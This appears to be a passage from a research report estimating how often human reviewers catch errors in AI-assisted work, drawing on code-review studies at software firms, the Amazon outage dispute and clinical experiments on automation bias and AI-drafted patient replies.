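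The 74% figure comes from only 31 responses, which gives a confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% said that a language model judged the outputs. The figure therefore shows how many teams use human evaluation, but doesn't support the claim that they use it "primarily". It also counts experts who check an agent's answers during development, so it covers more than the approval of actions.

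In some of the organisations, people do act as the last safeguard. One agent suggests repairs to computer systems, and engineers carry them out if they agree. Two other teams have a language model score its confidence in each response, then send experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample could reveal failures among the higher-scoring responses, provided the experts recognise them.

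Pan and colleagues do not report what share of errors any of these reviewers caught, and most of the teams would have struggled to measure it. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known correct outputs) and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring in use. For some agents, errors also come to light long after a reviewer has accepted the output. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals, for example, may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost.

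## Reviewing code written by AI

A developer who approves an agent's commands usually has seconds to judge each one. Someone who reviews the finished code can take hours, read all the changes together and send them back, so code review should be the stronger check. Software companies also keep detailed records of how long reviewers take and how much they comment, but they rarely record which approved changes were faulty.

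### What the reviewer is there to catch

A *pull request* is a proposal to change a shared codebase. The author, who may be a person or an AI agent, submits the altered lines with a description. Other developers can comment, ask for revisions or approve the change, and after approval someone merges it into the shared code. A pull request may contain many *commits*, the smaller changes the author saved along the way.

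Automated tests usually run before or alongside this review. A test runs the code on an input and compares the result with the expected answer. Tests are good at catching changes that break working code, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders above $100, but the new code gives it on orders above $10. A test with a $150 order will pass, and only a reviewer who knows the shop's policy is likely to notice the mistake.

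Teams rely on reviewers to catch misread requirements, missing security checks, poor design and tests that check the wrong thing. That last problem matters more when an agent writes both the code and its tests. If the agent misreads $100 as $10, its tests may contain the same error, and the code will then pass all of them.

The reviewer's catch rate should cover only the faults that get past the tests. If the tests stop 70 of 100 faulty changes and the reviewer stops 15 of the remaining 30, then the reviewer's catch rate is 50%, even though the two checks together stop 85%. An AI agent can run the tests and fix whatever fails before it submits a change. That removes the faults that are easiest to catch, so the reviewer's catch rate could fall even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

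Directly measuring the share of faults that reviewers catch requires planting known faults in pull requests and counting how many are caught. Several large studies from 2025 and 2026 used company records instead, so they can show how reviewers' work has changed but can't measure that share.

### More code, and perhaps faster reading

The amount of code that people could be asked to review has grown rapidly. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic.

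AI tools increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount that reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) attribute this to human bottlenecks between writing and releasing code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives their estimates, based on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive tools, and by 180% with autonomous agents. With agents, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

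If all the commits ended up in releases, each release would contain a little over twice as many as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of the extra commits probably never get that far, and agents may save their work more often, so reviewers don't necessarily have twice as much to read. Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in the whole process, which means that AI effort can't easily replace human effort. More AI code therefore adds little finished software unless people also do more of the remaining work, such as review.

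Faros AI, which sells software analytics, found a similar build-up in 2025 among more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests. Their average pull request was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer.

Those last two figures allow a rough estimate of reading speed. A reviewer who used to spend 30 minutes on a 200-line change was reading 400 lines an hour. With Faros's increases, the same reviewer would spend about 57 minutes on 508 lines, or roughly 530 lines an hour, which is a third faster. The true increase could be larger, because "review time" often includes hours when nobody is reading the request. The faster pace could also be harmless if the extra lines are repetitive.

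Faros's bug counts don't show whether faster reading let more faults through. Bugs rose by 9%, far less than merged pull requests, so if both counts cover the same work, there were about 45% fewer bugs per merged request. The code may have been better, the tests may have caught more, or many of the bugs may not have been found yet. Faros also compared teams that had chosen to use AI heavily with teams that hadn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

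### Firms where review became slower

The best evidence on how companies have responded comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, whose software companies use to track their engineering teams' work. The records cover coding, reviews, calendars, the adoption of AI tools, and *issues*, which are tasks that a team marks as resolved once the work is in use.

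Chen and Stratton estimated the effects of AI tools by comparing how work changed at a firm after it adopted them with how it changed over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. This *difference-in-differences* design works if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects delay adoption at some firms much more than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth.

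They published a version of the paper in August 2026 and updated it in November. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an article in his newsletter on software development, sets out the November results. The estimated effects of coding agents grew between the two versions:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Records end | March 2026 | August 2026 |
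| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small increase, not statistically significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The estimate for finished work is rather unstable. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase above 12%, but three months later their central estimate was above 12%. Agents may have improved during the months added in the later version, or firms may have learned to use them. Both versions show a large gap between code written and work finished.

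Much of that gap comes from review. After firms adopted agents, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose 56.1%, according to Woodruff. Requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change. In the August version, Chen and Stratton report that a larger share of changes needed revision.

This result contradicts the common claim that developers now approve AI-written code without careful review. Woodruff had made that claim two days earlier, writing that most teams turn review into "a rubber stamp", but he withdrew it after reading the paper. He points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

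The firms also moved people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so if the two estimates are comparable, reviewers gave each line about as much attention as before. That is better than reviewing each line less, but it is not obviously an improvement if each line is now more likely to contain a fault.

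More review comments don't necessarily mean a higher catch rate. A reviewer who notices half of all faults will comment more on code that has more faults, but will still miss half of them.

### What steady bug reports suggest

Chen and Stratton's result on bugs says more about whether the checks are working. They found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly negative. The number of bugs that reach users depends on three things:

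bugs that escape = changes × share that are faulty × share of faults that all checks miss

If a team submits 1,000 changes, 10% of them faulty, and its checks miss 20% of the faults, 20 bugs escape. If the team then submits 35.7% more changes of the same quality and still only 20 bugs escape, its checks must be missing about 15% of the faults. If the faulty share has also risen to 15%, they must be missing only about 10%.

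On that reasoning, steady bug reports would mean that checking has improved. Woodruff takes roughly this view. He says the gap between code written and software delivered exists because reviewers catch bad changes and send them back, and he calls the bottleneck "the control doing its job".

He may be right, but some of the gap is unfinished work in a longer queue, and users can't report bugs in changes that nobody has merged. If finished work is the better measure of volume, the increase was only 13.7%, and the team in the example would need to cut its miss rate from 20% to about 18%. The uncertainty in the estimates could easily be larger than that change.

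Any improvement could also have come from AI review tools, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted by November, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Bug reports are a poor guide to rare, severe failures. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, and a firm could record the same number of bugs in a year when one bug took down its whole service.

*Beyond Code Generation* cites a less reassuring 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. The study linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. The Faros teams showed no measurable improvement in their *change failure rate*, the share of releases that cause a problem in use. Of the standard software metrics, this is the closest to a residual failure rate, but it depends on both the quality of the code and how well every check catches problems. It could therefore stay steady if the code got better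 while review got worse, or the reverse.

### Repositories where review became lighter

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing there. It found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

But Awan also tracked 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. The arrival of agents in a repository therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline. Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development.

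These results conflict less with Chen and Stratton's than they first appear to, because a difference-in-differences estimate removes any trend that adopters share with the comparison group. If review were becoming lighter everywhere, a firm that adopted agents could show a large increase in review time relative to other firms and a smaller increase, or none, relative to its own past. The two studies' findings still differ on what agents add to the trend, perhaps because the studies covered different kinds of projects.

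For a reliability target, it hardly matters whether review has become lighter because of AI or a fashion for merging quickly. If reviewers now miss more, more failures get through. Awan's data can't show that they do miss more, though, because reviewers who approve more readily might just be receiving better code. Developers' testing habits improved somewhat after agents arrived, which gives that explanation some support.

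The largest effect Awan found was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. A clear description helps a reviewer understand what a change is for, but it can also lead the reviewer to check only whether the code matches the description. If an agent wrote both the code and the description, a misunderstanding in one will probably appear in the other.

### An automated reviewer at Anthropic

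Anthropic relies on AI to write its code more than most firms do. According to the company, Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The figure counts only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. It's probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

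The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and not their value. But the number of lines matters to reviewers, who have to read them. If colleagues spent an hour a day reviewing one engineer's code in 2024, they would need eight hours to read the new output at the same pace. In two hours, they could read only a quarter of it that carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

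It also presents evidence that the code is good. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, and its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May. A Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. This is a reasonable measure of how useful the agent is, but it has the same weakness as an approval rate when used as evidence about faults.

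To test the Claude model that reviews proposed changes, the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. It found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

All of these bugs had already got past Anthropic's tests and any human review. The result therefore estimates how much the automated reviewer adds to the existing checks, which is the right figure to use when combining safeguards in a safety case. If one change in 1,000 used to cause an incident, a reviewer that stopped a third of those changes would reduce the rate to one in 1,500.

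The test doesn't show that Claude reviews code better than people do, although Anthropic remarks that Claude is catching mistakes its engineers missed. Anthropic selected bugs that had caused incidents, so people had missed all of them. A fair comparison would also include bugs that people caught, and count how many of those Claude would have missed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many correct changes Claude flagged.

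The one-third figure may not hold for new code. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code that caused the incidents. Claude now writes most of the code it reviews, and a Claude reviewer is more likely to share blind spots with a Claude author than with a human one. If it does, it would catch less than a third of what people miss.

### The Amazon outages

Amazon's outages show how hard it can be to tell whether a human check failed or whether there was one at all. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about much of what happened.

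The first dispute concerns outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two in recent months. The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

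Amazon denied most of this in a public rebuttal that GeekWire describes as unusually pointed. It acknowledged one brief interruption in December 2025, which affected a single cloud cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 geographic regions. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company's explanation, "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon said the second outage never happened. But it told the Financial Times that it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", without explaining who counts as a peer.

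Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon blamed that outage on a faulty software deployment.

The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the incidents. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone removed that reference before the meeting. CNBC, which separately obtained internal documents, reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop.

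According to the newspaper's article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

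Both sides accept that an engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. For human review, it makes little difference whether the AI wrote the faulty change or its advice led someone to make it, because in both cases the company was relying on a person to notice that the AI was wrong, and the person didn't.

### What a senior signature could add

Whatever Amazon decided, other companies have adopted this kind of rule. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said their employer began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A second reader might catch what the first missed, but the fuel industry's guidance raises the question of why the second person would see something the first did not.

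In the wiki case, a senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date. Sign-off would then have added to the catch rate, because the engineer had a source of information other than the page. But a senior engineer who checked the change against the same page would have approved it.

Seniority may also be the wrong qualification. In Chen and Stratton's data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A mid-level engineer who works on the payment system every day could well judge a change to it better than a senior engineer who hasn't opened it for a year. If the rule sends most changes to a few senior people, they will also have less time for each.

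Much could depend on the relation between the two reviewers, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose ordinary review misses half of all faulty changes, and the senior engineer, working independently, would also miss half.

| Arrangement | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review only | 50% |
| Sign-off, independent of ordinary review | 25% |
| Sign-off with high dependence | 37.5% |
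| Sign-off with high dependence, and a less careful first reviewer | 52.5% |

The third row uses THERP's formula for high dependence, which raises the senior engineer's miss rate to 75% for faults that the first reviewer missed. The last row also assumes that the first reviewer is less careful because somebody more senior will look later, and misses 70% of faults instead of 50%. Slightly more faults then get through than without the sign-off. These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for Amazon or for the firm in the interview.

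The rule also has to cover the changes that fail. A rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the March incident, in which, according to Amazon, the AI gave advice but wrote none of the code. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes could have covered it, but only if engineers reported that they had consulted an AI tool. Amazon blames access controls for the December incident. If the agent already had permission to act on the live system, requiring a peer to approve its code would not have helped, but requiring a peer to approve its access might have.

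Amazon's explanation for March, that one engineer's mistake could spread too far, suggests a different remedy. The company can limit how much any single change affects, for example by releasing it to a small share of customers first. That would reduce the harm from faults that every reviewer missed.

Requiring a sign-off can reduce outages even if reviewers catch nothing. If waiting for a signature leads engineers to submit a fifth fewer AI-assisted changes, and the missing changes are as risky as the rest, a fifth of the failures will disappear even if the senior engineers approve everything they see. Treadwell's phrase "controlled friction" suggests that slowing people down may have been part of the purpose. That would be legitimate, but a company that saw fewer outages afterwards could easily overestimate how many failures its reviewers catch.

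Companies also have a strong incentive to remove the friction again. In Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Better tests and smaller changes could make review faster without lowering the catch rate. Approving changes without reading them would also make it faster, and a manager who tracks only the time to approval could not tell which of these caused the speedup.

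## Clinicians checking alerts, AI readings and AI drafts

Medical researchers have deliberately given reviewers wrong advice or text and counted how often they noticed, which the software companies in the previous section mostly have not done. The catch rates are mostly low but depend heavily on the task. Clinicians may have to decide whether to act on a warning, check an AI's diagnosis or its reading of a scan, or edit text that an AI has drafted. Clinicians editing a draft get no sign that anything is wrong with it, whereas those responding to a warning at least know where to look.

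### Acting on a warning

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software can compare the order with the patient's record and warn of problems such as a drug interaction or an allergy. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the warning. Although the software is checking the doctor here, AI developers use people in much the same way when an automated monitor raises alerts about an AI system and an employee decides which ones matter.

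Clinicians override most warnings about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. The average override rate, the share of warnings that clinicians rejected, was 79.8%, and it ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an earlier analysis of 16 studies, put the average at 90%. The results differ so much between studies that neither average is a good guide to a particular hospital.

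Like an approval rate, an override rate is not a miss rate, because clinicians are right to reject many warnings, for example when a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. To find out how many overrides were justified, researchers have pharmacists or doctors compare the reasons given with guidelines and the patient's record. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

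Combining the two rates gives an upper limit on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = share accepted ÷ (share accepted + share overridden × share of overrides that were inappropriate)

This is an upper limit because it assumes that every warning the clinician accepted was good. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, has the figures needed to calculate it. The next table applies the formula to one of those studies, in which Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient prescriptions from 2009 to 2011.

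| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 78% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 43% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 24% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings almost equally often, yet they could have caught three times as large a share of the real allergy problems as of the real kidney problems. A manager who saw only the override rates would have concluded that allergy and kidney warnings worked equally well and that interaction warnings worked better than either.

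The upper limit on the catch rate also depends heavily on which overrides reviewers judge appropriate. In another study by Nanji and colleagues, at a teaching hospital, reviewers approved of 62% of the overridden interaction warnings instead of 12%, which raises the limit from 43% to 55%. The doctors there may have had better reasons, or the reviewers may have been more lenient.

Few studies have tracked what happened to the patients. Only five of the 44 studies in the 2025 review assessed clinical outcomes. Five studies in the 2020 review looked at harm from drugs, and the review lists all five as finding more harm where overrides were inappropriate.

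### More warnings, less attention

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians ignore warnings. The study used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013, including about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Acceptance of the drug warnings was below 1%.

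Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five it would fall to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit. If the additional reminders cause the drop, a hospital that adds a fourth would see fewer accepted in total, even if the new one is useful.

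The link between receiving more reminders and accepting fewer may not be causal, or not entirely. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and a clinician who ignores a reminder is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders could lead to receiving more of them. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in their share.

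Simple tiredness doesn't explain the results very well. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a warning, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline after their launch. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The number of warnings per case and how often they repeat seem to matter more than the length of the working day. The process industry's alarm limits address roughly the same problem.

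Clinicians can keep heeding specific warnings for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how their bodies process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance was 96% in emergency care but 43% in rheumatology. It was 40% for patients who had taken such painkillers before, which suggests that some overrides were informed decisions.

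### Checking an AI's reading of a scan

When a clinician wrongly ignores a warning, the clinician's own mistake remains. When an AI proposes the answer, the clinician can also make a mistake by accepting a wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues measured this in 2023 with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls their result the clearest experimental estimate.

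The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had chosen a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column combines the two results for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 images.

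| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The column for wrong suggestions is close to a catch rate, and even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. More worryingly, the combined column shows that review by inexperienced or moderately experienced radiologists lowered accuracy below the 70% that accepting every suggestion would have achieved. This happened because they also changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

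Whether review helps therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. At these rates, the very experienced group improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong on more than 28% of images. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is just over 50%. A system good enough to sell would presumably be wrong much less often than either threshold, so the radiologists would do more harm than good by this measure.

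That conclusion is probably too harsh, because it treats every change of category as equally important, and some changes don't affect what happens to the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, deals with this by grouping the BI-RADS categories by the treatment they lead to. It also counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a radiologist who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then gives a different wrong answer from one who copies it.

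Dratsch also compares radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct with their accuracy when they were wrong. Correct suggestions may have helped them reach 80%, so the gap may overstate how far wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy from its unaided level.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which provides the missing baseline. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

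| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong advice clearly changed the judgement of the inexperienced readers, who without it had been as accurate as anyone. The very experienced readers' ratings didn't change, which is more encouraging than Dratsch's result, but each figure comes from only 30 readings. The task was also different, since these readers had to dismiss something the AI had pointed out. A reader who has to find an aneurysm that the AI overlooked gets no such prompt.

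Other experiments had similar results. In a chest X-ray experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulation with 223 health professionals found that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. The tenfold figure must refer to odds unless fewer than one in ten unaided decisions were accurate. According to the same article, explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice and sometimes makes them trust it more.

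### Diagnosis with a language model

Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which clinicians might find harder to contradict than a category on a scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

There is evidence that wrong advice from language models misleads doctors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a voice-based assistant, also reports a sign of overreliance. It notes that most earlier trials used written cases. A written case gives the doctor all the facts from the start, whereas in a live consultation a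 wrong suggestion could also affect which questions the doctor asks next.

Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. So the doctors with access must have passed over, or never asked for, a lot of correct advice.

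In both that trial and Dratsch's experiment, people were poor at telling when the machine was right, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A deployer who responds to automation bias by urging reviewers to be more sceptical may find that they reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones, as in Gan and Gan's model.

The best counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Some patients in the trial used a chatbot called PreA as part of their referral to a specialist. If the doctors had simply adopted PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors whose patients had not used it. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

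They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the model's output. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was usually right and the doctors agreed with it. The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

### Editing an AI's draft

Many health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages and rely on a doctor to read each draft and catch errors before it goes out. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well this review works with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area.

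Each doctor reviewed 18 drafted replies to fictional patients and could edit them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

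PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. If one draft in 100 had a serious error and reviewers missed two-thirds of those errors, about one draft in 150 would still have a serious error after review.

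Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a doctor has checked the content, and a health system that tracked only how often doctors edit drafts would overestimate how often they catch errors.

Nineteen of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Like the participants in Yan's experiment on agent approvals, the doctors had little idea how much they were missing.

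The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only four errors and 20 doctors. The doctors had never met these patients, and a patient's own doctor might catch more errors, for example by remembering that a child has diabetes. But more than one in five drafts was faulty, and if serious errors are rarer in practice, doctors may be even less watchful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts had already made the doctors less attentive.

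In live use, doctors seem to rely on such drafts less than the simulation suggests. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. Poor drafts may keep doctors alert. If so, the catch rate could fall as drafts improve, because doctors who no longer have to fix every message have less reason to read each one closely.

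Human review has worked much better for clinical notes that software produces from speech. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of the same notes, people corrected about 88% of the notes that had such an error. That is close to the 90% that a process plant can usually claim for an operator.

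The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the gap. A doctor who checks a note was in the room and can compare the text with what the patient said. Speech software also tends to produce wrong words, which a reader can see on the page. *For the record* says that omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there. The errors involving the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were both omissions. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note, which is a long time for a doctor with a full list of patients.

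### A trial where less human reading worked

The strongest case for relying less on human reviewers comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

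*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper summarising the results, reports that reading work fell by 44%. Standard practice requires 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, so a 44% cut leaves 1,120. If every mammogram was read at least once, only about 12% were read a second time.

Radiologists with AI support nevertheless found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, without a significant rise in false positives. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate alone doesn't prove that screening improved. However, most of them were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes harmless cancers a less likely explanation for the increase.

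The more telling measure is the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found between one screening and the next. These include cancers that screening missed, so their rate is the closest figure here to a residual failure rate. It was 12% lower with AI support. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did, but it did not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

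Reducing review worked partly because the AI selected which screenings got a second reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* analyses Norwegian data in which the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening. If Swedish cancers were similar, two radiologists still looked at most of the detectable cancers, even though few women had a second reading. A deployer can in this way greatly reduce the share of items reviewed while only slightly reducing the share of failures reviewed.

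In the same data, only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score, so over half of the cancers that screening missed would have gone to a single radiologist under MASAI's rule. Some of them were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them.

MASAI doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI gives a low score to a mammogram with cancer, the patient depends on one radiologist, and the overall results don't show how often that radiologist found the cancer. The results also can't separate the effect of fewer readings from that of the decision support. A person still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support removing human readers altogether.

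It does show that a deployer can sometimes do without a separate catch rate. The researchers compared complete systems in ordinary use and waited to see which cancers each had missed. If the combined result meets the target, it matters less how much the radiologists and the AI each contributed, at least until the software, the readers or the patients change. This approach works only if failures eventually come to light and there are enough cases to count them.

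The human baseline was also imperfect. In the German screening programme, two readers per mammogram detected only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. AI review compares more favourably with that baseline than it would with a reviewer who caught 99%.

The same paper describes a design that keeps a wrong AI result from influencing the first two opinions. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, though it saves no reading time.

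### Skill after routine use of AI

Working with the AI may also lower a reviewer's catch rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors search for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can highlight possible growths on screen during the examination.

Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study at four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021. After that, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing 795 from before its introduction with 648 from afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

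Before exposure to AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients, compared with 22.4% afterward. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

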